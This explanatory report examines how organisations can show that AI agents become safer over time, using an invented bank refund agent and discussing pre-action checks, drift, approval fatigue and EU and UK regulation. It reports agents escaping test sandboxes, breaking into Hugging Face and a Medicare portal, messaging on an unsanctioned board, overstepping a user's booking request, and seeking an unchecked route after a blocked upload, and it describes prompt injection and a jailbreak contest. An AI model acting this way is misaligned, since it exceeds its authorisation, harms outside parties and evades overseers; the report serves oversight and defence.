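# Showing that AI agents become safer over time: what regulators, boards and security teams expect beyond checks on each action

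## Background: two different questions about an agent's safety

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, such as sending a payment or changing a record, with limited human input. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she has a refund coming, someone still has to send the money, but an agent that makes the same mistake can send it itself.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agentic AI, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent takes in information, plans several steps, acts through its tools, checks the result and updates what it has stored. Its permissions determine which tools and records it may use, and its memory keeps notes from one task to the next. A small error early in the loop can lead to large consequences, and the people responsible for the agent often check on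 it only occasionally.

Organisations that run agents therefore face two questions. Did something check each risky action before it happened? And does anyone watch the agent over months of use, correct it, and know whether it is getting safer? People can easily mistake a good answer to the first question for an answer to both.

An agent usually involves two organisations. The provider develops the AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work. The distinction matters because the provider can change the system after the deployer has approved it.

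### A bank's refund agent

A bank uses an agent to settle card-refund claims. (The bank, its agent and all its figures are invented.) The bank, which is the deployer, bought the agent from a provider. About 10,000 claims come in each month. A customer writes that a shop charged her twice, or that a parcel never came. The agent reads the claim, looks up her account and the card transaction, and pays or refuses the refund.

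The bank has set three rules. The agent may pay up to €200 on its own and must pass anything larger to a member of staff. It may pay only to the card the customer used for the purchase. It must not refund a purchase that the shop has already refunded.

All major US banks now use AI agents, in payments among other functions, according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report.

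Before a payment runs, the bank applies a pre-action check, in which software or a person decides whether to allow the action, limit it, block it or pass it to someone else. Suppose the agent proposes 80 payments in January that break one of the rules. Each is an attempted violation, whether or not a check stops it. The checks stop 72, which are near misses, meaning failures caught before they did harm. The other 8 are escaped violations. They go through, perhaps because the shop's own refund had not yet reached the bank's records. An incident is an escaped violation that causes harm or could have. All 8 count as incidents at this bank, because a wrong refund always costs somebody money or could.

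Real cases are harder to classify. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes one that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed in November 2026, in which an agent wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. This was a near miss if a check caught the scripts, but if the agent merely happened to stop, OpenAI was lucky and could not report that as a control.

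### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose a director asks whether the refund agent is safe. The staff might answer that a particular action was permitted, that the agent still meets the standard the bank used to approve it, or that the agent is safer than it was. People often confuse these three claims, although any one of them can be true while the other two are false.

Suppose the bank approved the agent in January on condition that no more than 20 wrong payments a month get through. It reviews the agent's performance in March, June and September, and each time someone also examines one payment closely.

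| Month (invented figures) | Wrong payments that got through | Was the payment pulled out permitted? | Within the limit of 20? | Safer than at the previous reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8 | none pulled out | yes | no earlier reading |
| March | 18 | no | yes | no |
| June | 60 | yes | no | no |
| September | 30 | no | no | yes |

June was the agent's worst month, yet the bank could produce thousands of genuine records of correct payments from it. The one somebody picked out was a €45 refund for a hotel bill charged twice. The agent had sent the right amount to the right card, and the charge had not already been refunded.

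In March the reviewer found a €60 refund for a purchase that the shop had already refunded. That payment broke a rule, but the agent still met its standard, which allows some failures. However, the number of failures had more than doubled since January, so the agent was moving toward its limit.

In September, the payment in question went to the wrong card and the agent was well over its limit, yet the number of wrong payments had halved since June. The agent was safer than in June but nearly four times worse than in January. A claim of improvement is therefore meaningless without the date of the comparison. A baseline is the measured state of an agent at a stated date, against which the bank compares later periods. If an agent met its limit at approval and misses it now, it cannot be safer by that measure than it was at approval, so any improvement reported for that month relies on a later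 and worse baseline.

"Permitted" also needs care, because what software lets an agent do is a poor guide to what anyone authorised. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian user who asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The booking system let the assistant do this, but the user had not explicitly approved it, and presumably neither had the customer who lost the place.

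### Why an approval goes stale

An approval in January is a judgement about the agent as it was then. Drift is any change in an agent's behaviour or surroundings after approval, including upgrades that the bank asked for and changes that nobody noticed.

Some drift occurs when the provider replaces the model underneath the refund agent with a newer one. The new model may be better at nearly everything but more likely to treat "the parcel came late" as "the parcel never came". The bank's rules and the product's name stay the same.

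The bank also causes drift. It lets the agent open attachments so that customers can send in receipts, which exposes the model to text written by strangers. Some of that text may contain instructions meant for the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Qi and colleagues note that such an attack may make a chatbot produce misleading text, but can make an agent with tools take actions that nobody can reverse. The bank gradually expands the agent's permissions too. It raises the €200 limit to €500 in a busy month, and later lets the agent correct customers' card details. Each step looks small compared with the one before, and nobody checks the combined changes against what the bank approved.

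Changes to an agent's memory are harder to see. The last stage of the loop that Qi and colleagues describe updates the agent's memory and the material it retrieves, so an agent can change without anyone releasing a new version. Suppose the refund agent noted in spring, when an airline was cancelling flights every day, that this airline's passengers are usually right. By autumn the flights are running again, but the note still makes the agent more likely to pay claims it should question.

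Staff oversight can also weaken. In January, the two people who handle claims above the limit read every file. By summer, the agent's suggested decisions have been right several hundred times in a row, and the staff approve each new one in seconds. The bank's protection is weaker, even though the software hasn't changed. Hindustan Times lists weakening human monitoring, together with silent drift in performance, among the ways people gradually lose control of an AI system. Having too much to review can also weaken monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the ones that matter.

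Even if an agent did not change, the conditions it works in would. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) describes a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, which looks at what happens when an organisation's agents deal with those of customers, suppliers and unknown outside parties. The refund agent might have been approved after handling claims written by people. A year later, some of its claims could come from software that keeps rewording and resubmitting a refused claim.

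Some behavior that looks like drift is not a change in the agent, though. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist and former official of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank supervisor, told Reuters that agents can behave after deployment in ways that testing and validation had not identified. In some of those cases, the agent would probably always have behaved that way in that situation, but no test had covered it. The bank has much the same problem either way, because January's evidence does not cover what the agent is doing now.

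The vocabulary for this is fairly settled. Re-validation is testing an agent again after a change, before anyone relies on the earlier approval. A regression test is one that the bank keeps and reruns after every change to see whether a fixed failure has returned. Graduated autonomy means widening or narrowing what an agent may do alone according to its measured record, so the €200 limit could go down as well as up. Post-market monitoring is the EU AI Act's term for a provider's collection and review of experience with a system in use, to find what needs correcting. Continuous assurance is the repeated collection of evidence that a deployed agent still meets the conditions under which the bank approved it. It can succeed year after year without showing that the agent has become safer.

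### Why the demand grew in 2026

Part of the reason is that agents do more. Srikumar and Nguyen report that "action" tools, which edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27% of the tools agents use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The larger part of the reason is a series of cases in which agents reached systems they weren't authorised to reach.

The best documented case began inside OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was running cybersecurity tests on several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Agents stuck on the test tasks escaped their isolated environment, looked for answers elsewhere, and between 11 and 13 July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) summarises an investigation by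 the research institute METR, which found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message on the board to 12 May. One internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who led the response to an outage in early July did not recognise its significance. They repaired what they had found and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet by another route, and the alert that led to their discovery came only on 19 July. OpenAI then quarantined the main model involved and delayed training runs. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued the company in November, calling the breach "only one of 80 known incidents".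 That number is an allegation, and OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

An earlier intrusion, on 19 June Australian time, came to light later. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one agency and broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after a retrospective review, and on 10 September it emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, according to documents tabled in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The Australian government has since announced an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*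 (2026). At the end of July, Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Mousicos's *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (2026).

The intrusions at Hugging Face and Medicare are less relevant to a refund agent than the headlines suggest, partly because they involved internal models without the usual safeguards. Business Standard reports that no bank has suffered anything similar. Agents in ordinary use do go wrong, though. Srikumar and Nguyen mention one inside Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March. The intrusions are still relevant to the bank because people found out so late. Only after the breach did OpenAI find that attempts to probe forbidden parts of its systems, and unauthorised messages between agents, had become more frequent during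 a training run that fed into the main model. Checking any single action would not have revealed that rise, because it only showed up in counts over time. Srikumar and Nguyen argue more generally that limits on what an agent can do assume somebody has predicted the failure, so monitoring is there to catch the rest.

OpenAI now offers evidence that it has improved. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company monitors its models live during tests, and that this had let it notify New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. The Medicare notice had taken twelve weeks. If Kwon's account is right, OpenAI has become much faster at detecting and reporting intrusions, but this doesn't show whether its agents attempt them less often.

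## What a check before each action shows, and what it leaves open

A pre-action check can stop an agent's attempt to break a rule, but it does little to change how often the agent tries. A bank can therefore have very good checks on an agent that is getting worse, and the records of those checks may not show it.

### From a proposal to a decision

The model inside the refund agent cannot move money itself. It can only write a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and gives the details, such as a refund of €240 to the card ending 4417. The check runs before that request reaches the payment system.

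Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, sets out one such check in detail, an open specification called the Open Agent Passport. At the bank it would work roughly like this:

1. The agent proposes the €240 refund.
2. The software that runs the agent intercepts the call and holds it.
3. The check looks up the agent's credential, a signed file listing what this agent may do and within what limits. If the credential has expired or doesn't cover refunds, the check blocks the call.
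4. The check finds the bank's policy on refunds and compares the details of the call with each rule: the amount, the card, and whether the shop has already paid. If it finds no policy, it blocks the call.
5. If no rule forbids the payment, the check either allows it or, because €240 is above the agent's limit, passes it to a member of staff.
6. The check signs and stores a record of the call, the decision and the reason.

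The rules use only simple comparisons and lists, so the same call always gets the same answer. The median decision took 53 milliseconds in Uchibeke's tests. If the check breaks down, the call does not run. The published software does not yet pass calls to a person, so an organisation that wants this has to build it.

An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, adds another possible result of a check, letting the action go ahead in a reduced form. For example, the bank's software could hide most of the card number from the agent, or give it only the records for the disputed purchase. The article also separates the point where software decides from the point where something enforces the decision. Many companies can score an action's risk, but the action proceeds anyway because nothing in the live system waits for the score.

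Human approval needs enforcement too. Course slides from UT Austin describe tying each approval to a code computed from the exact request, so an agent cannot get approval for one action and then carry out another. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries also advise deciding on each request.

### Rules, a second model, or a person

Fixed rules work well for questions with a definite answer, such as whether €240 is more than €200, but much less well for judgments, such as whether "the parcel came late" is grounds for a refund. They also depend on somebody knowing what each tool does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used a language model to sort tools into categories such as spending and deleting, then simulated rules that banned a whole category. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped, and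 stopped 4% that they should have left alone. Asking the user about doubtful cases cut the misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%.

A second model can judge meaning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that reviews the work of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Fixed rules first let through actions that cannot change anything and edits inside the user's project. A classifier, which is a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, checks the rest. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removes so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops and asks a person.

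The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

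The remaining option is to ask a person, who may know things that no software does. Some systems let the reviewer edit a request before approving it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). But people asked to approve too many actions stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of careless review, since most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. For better evidence, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, did not tell them what it was measuring, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked it in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of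 the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They were probably less careful because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for its own product, but it is hard to attribute such a low refusal rate to these limitations alone.

People did better in Yan's study, which used everyday tasks and 113 participants from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action still approved 40.3% of those seven. Some of these approvals were a matter of taste, since 30 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding the phone call, they approved about 32% of the actions that went beyond the request, such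 as reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

Another group wrote standing rules before the day began, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still faced repeated decisions. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. Their rules stopped about 20 percentage points fewer of these actions than requiring approval for every action did. Participants in every group said they felt well in control.

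Approval decisions also depend on what the request shows. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers a mixture of safe and unsafe requests. Those who saw an ordinary short prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe ones. This fell to 32.5% with a full log of the agent's earlier steps and 24.2% with a statement of what those steps added up to, although the difference between those two could be chance. The median decision took 33 seconds with the statement and 16 with the short prompt. If the bank gives its staff better information but no more time, fatigue may cancel some of the gain.

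*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that human review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving actions out of habit or pressure to keep working. So the bank should be cautious about raising the refund agent's limit just because staff have approved its last 300 suggestions.

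Organisations combine the methods. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sequence in which rules first block actions that are always forbidden, other rules then allow low-risk actions, and a person sees only what remains. At the bank, software could block any payment to the wrong card and allow small refunds that meet every rule, leaving staff few enough claims to read properly.

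### The case for checking first

The best argument for checks outside the model is that nobody knows how to make a language model reliably resist manipulation. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). In SQL injection, an older attack, somebody types database commands into an ordinary form, and programmers can stop it by keeping commands and data apart. A language model doesn't separate the two, because it processes its instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and advises designers to put most of their effort into fixed limits on what the system can do. If a customer hides an instruction in a receipt and the refund agent follows it, a €200 limit in the payment software still holds.

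A check also acts before the money leaves. ISACA points out that even a complete audit trail only helps an organisation investigate something that has already happened. The check leaves an audit trail too, and a record made at the moment of decision is more useful than an explanation put together afterwards.

Uchibeke reports what looks like strong evidence from a public contest run by the company APort. Participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers, with a $5,000 prize for beating the hardest level. The easiest level had a permissive policy, with high limits and no restriction on who could receive money, and 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%). In 202 of the attempts, the model never requested a transfer. The policy check decided the other 586 and allowed 581 of them. Seven of the successes date from before the check was fully in place. The hardest level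 used the same model and interface with a strict policy, and none of 879 attempts succeeded, even though participants sometimes convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate.

The strict policy was "zero capabilities, $0 limit". It barred all transfers, so a working check should produce zero successful thefts. The result shows that nobody got past the check by talking, but not how well a policy would perform if it had to let honest payments through, as the refund agent's must. The paper gives no figure for honest payments at that level. Participants also chose which levels to try, so the groups of attackers may have differed. The paper discloses that Uchibeke founded the company whose product was tested.

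Zero successes also leave room for a small true rate. Suppose each attempt had the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no success in 879 attempts is then (1 − *p*)^879. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/879) ≈ 0.0034

so the result is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate of up to about 0.34%, or one attempt in roughly 300. Even that is optimistic, because the attempts were not independent. The easiest and hardest levels alone account for 1,667 attempts, but the whole contest had only 1,151 sessions, so some people must have tried repeatedly in a single session. Someone who repeats a failed trick ten times has not provided ten separate tests. If the 879 attempts were worth only 300 independent ones, the upper limit would be about 1%.

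Results are more mixed for a check that must let useful work continue. *AIRGuard* (2026) reports that its check on each action reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against one model from 36.3% to 5.5%. On a different test with another model, it preserved 76.0% of the agent's usefulness on harmless tasks, compared with 52.0% and 42.0% for two other defences. A bank should expect a check like this to greatly reduce successful attacks without eliminating them, and to prevent some legitimate work.

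### What a working check still lets through

Suppose the refund agent's new model does treat late parcels as missing and refunds them all. Each refund is under €200, goes to the right card and isn't a duplicate, so the check allows it, as the bank designed it to. Nobody foresaw the problem, so the bank wrote no rule against it. The refunds therefore won't appear in any count of violations or attempted violations until someone notices them by other means.

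In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) tested an agent that screened new customers against sanctions lists at a Vietnamese bank. The agent ran in shadow mode, meaning alongside the bank's normal process as a trial. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations list, because a wrongly configured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Because the rule was fixed, it would repeat the same error whenever it processed the same name. A check on the agent's permissions would presumably not have intervened, since screening customers was the agent's job.

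Permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden result. A fraudster with a false claim for €900 could instead submit five claims for €180 each, and a separate check on each payment would allow all five. Uchibeke acknowledges this weakness and describes a draft extension that would keep running totals.

Totals will not catch every case. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary figures. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent may send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The request breaks the user's instruction only because the agent put the raw invoices in the file several steps earlier. The researchers built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from.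 It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when they used it to block actions, the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor relies on a history of earlier steps, which a check on single actions does not have.

Finally, a check covers only the actions that pass through it. Uchibeke's design relies on the software running the agent to call the check every time, and offers no protection if an attacker controls that software. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents also look for other routes when one is closed. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier stopped it only because the second route was also checked.

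### How attempts become escaped violations

For the violations that the rules do cover, the relation between the agent and the check is simple:

escaped violations = attempted violations × share missed

For the bank in January, that was 80 × 10% = 8. The next figures are a separate set for the same bank, given per 1,000 claims so that the effect of a change is easier to see.

| Invented figures, per 1,000 claims | Attempted violations | Share missed | Escaped violations |
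|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 5% | 0.60 |
| A model update doubles the attempts | 24 | 5% | 1.20 |
| Training or redesign halves the attempts | 6 | 5% | 0.30 |

At 10,000 claims a month, the bank goes from 6 wrong payments to 12 after the update, or to 3 after the training. The same check stops 95% of violations in all three rows, so an auditor who examined only the check could not tell that the bank makes four times as many wrong payments after the update as after the training.

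Attempts can rise or fall for several reasons. Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous actions: the agent is too eager to help, it makes an honest mistake, someone hijacks it with a prompt injection, or it pursues a goal of its own. The company says it does not currently see the last of these in practice. A new model might make the refund agent more eager to satisfy angry customers. Fraudsters might also learn what to write in a claim, which would increase attempts even though the agent had not changed.

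The bank can also reduce escapes by improving the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with artificial examples. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier and reports that the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. With the same number of attempts, that would cut escapes by about two-fifths. Customers would be safer, but the agent would try to do the wrong thing as often as before.

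All three rows of the table assume that the share missed stays at 5%, which is often false. Training may mostly remove the crude violations that the check was already catching. If attempts fall from 12 to 6 and the check would have blocked all six that training removed, 0.60 still escape, so customers are no better off and the share missed has risen to 10%. An update could also produce new kinds of violation that the check is bad at recognising. Where staff make some of the decisions, more attempts also give them more claims to read, which worsens fatigue. If doubling the attempts pushed the share missed from 5% to 8%, 1.92 violations would escape per 1,000 claims, more than three times the starting figure.

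### Why a falling number of blocks is ambiguous

The check records what it blocks, so blocks are easiest for the bank to count and tempting to show a director. Suppose the number of blocked payments falls from 114 a month to 57. The table gives four possible reasons.

| Invented monthly figures | Claims | Attempted violations | Blocked | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 | 120 | 114 | 6 |
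| The agent improved | 10,000 | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| The bank loosened its rules | 10,000 | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| The check got worse at detecting violations | 10,000 | 120 | 57 | 63 |
| Customers made fewer claims | 5,000 | 60 | 57 | 3 |

The agent is better in only one of these cases. If the bank loosened its rules, perhaps by raising the limit from €200 to €500, the agent proposes the same payments as before, but 60 of them no longer count as violations. Each month, 63 payments that the old rules would have forbidden now go out. That is as many as when the check fails, yet the bank's figures look as good as if the agent had improved. Dividing by the number of claims would identify the case where customers made fewer claims, but it would not distinguish between the other three.

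A high number of blocks is also hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a block by the classifier, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. That may be right, but false alarms alone could in principle produce the same figure. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. In the contest that Uchibeke describes, 173 of the 2,419 blocks were for requests that the software could not evaluate because details were missing or badly formed.

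Blocked actions are still worth recording. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack, and the early failures may give warning. A sudden rise in blocked refunds might therefore mean that someone has started testing the bank's defences, even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

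## What regulators require once an agent is in use

Regulators mostly require organisations to keep their AI systems within the rules and to correct any system that breaks them. Very few texts require the system itself to become safer, and the one that comes closest is voluntary.

The texts may require an organisation to check an action before it runs, monitor the system in use, correct a failure, reassess the system after a change, or improve it. A bank could do the first four with great care and still let its refund agent make eight wrong payments every month for years (an invented figure), because new kinds of failure kept replacing the ones it had fixed.

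The object of the verb matters too. A company that has to improve its procedures does not necessarily have to improve its AI.

### Does the EU AI Act cover the refund agent?

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are products, or safety parts of products, that already need outside approval under EU law, such as lifts and medical devices. The others serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring staff and deciding who gets public benefits. Two of the listed purposes mainly concern financial firms: judging whether a person is creditworthy (with an exception for systems that detect fraud), and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance.

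Settling refund claims is not on the list, so the refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk, and the Act's monitoring and correction duties for high-risk systems would not apply to the bank or its provider. Customers must still be able to tell they are dealing with an AI system, and the bank still has its ordinary duties under payment and data protection law.

That could change even if the software stays the same. Suppose the bank's lending department starts using the agent's assessments of refund claims to decide which customers may borrow more. The agent would then be helping to judge creditworthiness, which is on the list of high-risk uses. Under Article 25, a deployer that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the many legal duties of a provider. Quite possibly, nobody in the lending department would know that the bank had taken on these duties.

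### The duties on high-risk systems

Another example, also with an invented agent and figures, shows how the duties fit together. The bank buys a second agent from a provider, this one to decide credit card applications. The agent judges creditworthiness, so it is high-risk.

The provider's work starts with Article 9, on risk management, which requires it to identify the risks that the agent poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are and reduce them. The provider must repeat this process throughout the agent's life, using evidence from real use. If the agent misreads foreign payslips, for example, the provider must treat that as a new risk, even if no test had covered it. The provider must also test the agent against measures and thresholds set in advance. For instance, it might decide that the agent may wrongly refuse at most 3% of sound applicants.

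Article 14 requires the provider to design the agent so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override or reverse its decisions, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But awareness may not be enough to prevent that bias. It might not have changed much for the testers Anthropic hired, most of whom approved a dangerous command.

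The bank has its own duties as deployer under Article 26. It must use the agent as the provider's instructions describe, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and keep the agent's logs for at least six months. It must also monitor the agent and tell the provider what it finds. If it has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A bank that follows the existing EU rules on its internal governance automatically meets the monitoring duty, so how closely it monitors the credit agent depends largely on banking law.

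*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how the agent performs throughout its lifetime, so waiting for complaints is not enough. Some of that data may come from deployers such as the bank. The data must let the provider evaluate the agent's "continuous compliance" with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Articles 9 and 14. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the agent interacts with other AI systems, which could matter if applicants begin sending agents of their own. The provider must set all this out in a monitoring plan.

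If monitoring gives a provider reason to think that its system no longer complies, Article 20 requires the provider to immediately bring the system back into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents, meaning those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. For the credit agent, the most likely serious incident is a breach of fundamental rights, for instance if it refuses women more often than men with the same finances. The provider must normally report an incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, then investigate and take corrective action. Article 73 does not cover near misses, because they have not led to harm.

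Before selling the agent, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the agent meets the Act's requirements. For a credit agent, the provider does this itself, without an outside body. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", roughly a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the agent's purpose. A provider that expects to replace the underlying model every few months therefore has a strong incentive to describe those replacements in advance. This is reasonable if the provider explains how it will test each new model, but much less so if it only states that it will use new models.

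The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III, which include credit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for products. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which sets out the text Parliament adopted on 16 June, explains that the Act was simplified because technical standards and national arrangements for supervision and assessment were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

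The Omnibus also loosened the rules on monitoring plans. The original Article 72 required the European Commission to adopt a binding implementing act by 2 February 2026, with a template and a list of what each plan had to include. The amended version gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance that includes a template. If the Commission takes until then, providers of credit agents will see the template three months before their duties begin. Financial institutions may build the plan into the systems they already have under financial services law, as long as the protection is equivalent.

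### Could continuing compliance require improvement?

The Act arguably requires improvement indirectly. Under Article 9, a provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. Under Article 8, compliance has to take account of "the generally acknowledged state of the art". If a new technique halves wrongful refusals and the rest of the industry adopts it, a provider that keeps the old one may no longer be reducing the risk as far as feasible, and would then have to improve its agent to remain compliant.

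This argument probably works against a provider that falls behind its competitors, but it is much weaker against one whose agent gets worse while staying within its limit. Article 9 allows remaining risk that is "judged to be acceptable", and the provider makes that judgment first. If the limit is 3%, the share of sound applicants whom the credit agent wrongly refuses could rise from 1% to 2.9% over two years and be within the limit at every review. A regulator could object that the limit was too generous or that the provider had failed to investigate the trend, but would find it harder to object simply because the agent had become worse. No court has had to decide this, since the duties do not yet apply.

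### The UK relies on existing rules

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector* describes this as a deliberate choice by regulators to apply existing rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, has not asked for new powers over AI. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that the priority was to use its existing powers fully, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

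On 19 October the FCA published a paper on good practice in AI and areas for improvement, with 20 short case studies. The paper creates no new requirements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) points out. A bank can therefore depart from the examples, but it still has to show that it meets existing requirements. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) predicts that the FCA will become more demanding as firms depend more on AI and give it more autonomy.

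According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the FCA found that firms that safely use AI monitor the results customers actually get, define when staff must escalate a problem, and plan for changes a supplier might make to its model. Other firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who would handle problems. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* explains that when risks emerged, these firms had no clear way to escalate them or challenge a decision.

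The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) also mentions that some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, a failing that matters especially for agents. For example, when the bank lets the refund agent correct customers' card details, it may keep counting only wrong refunds because that is what its monthly report has always contained. The figures could then look excellent while the agent attaches fraudsters' cards to customers' accounts.

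Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, presented the paper in a 2026 speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. The Paypers reports that the FCA now says agentic systems need "continuous, conditional assurance". "Conditional" probably means that an approval holds only while certain conditions are met, such as the bank's limit of 20 wrong payments a month. That would be considerably stricter than an annual review, but an agent that let through 18 wrong payments every month would stay within the limit indefinitely.

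Legal 500 reports that the FCA's existing rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, which goes further than Article 73 of the AI Act. It quotes Rusu as saying that near-miss reporting for agents is "becoming a national security priority" as well as a regulatory one. How much firms must report depends largely on what counts as "significant". In January the bank's checks stopped 72 payments that broke a rule, and the FCA presumably does not want a report on each one. It might well want to know if 40 of them came from the same hidden instruction in a forged receipt, since other banks would soon receive that receipt too.

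### What the FCA said about agents in November

On 24 November, the FCA followed the paper with a statement on agents. Its central demand, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, is that firms show they understand their systems, how autonomous those systems are, what risks they create and which controls can manage those risks "in real time and in stress situations". The firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether they built the agent or bought it. A firm that breaks existing requirements could face fines or public censure, and the FCA can also ban individuals from regulated work or prosecute.

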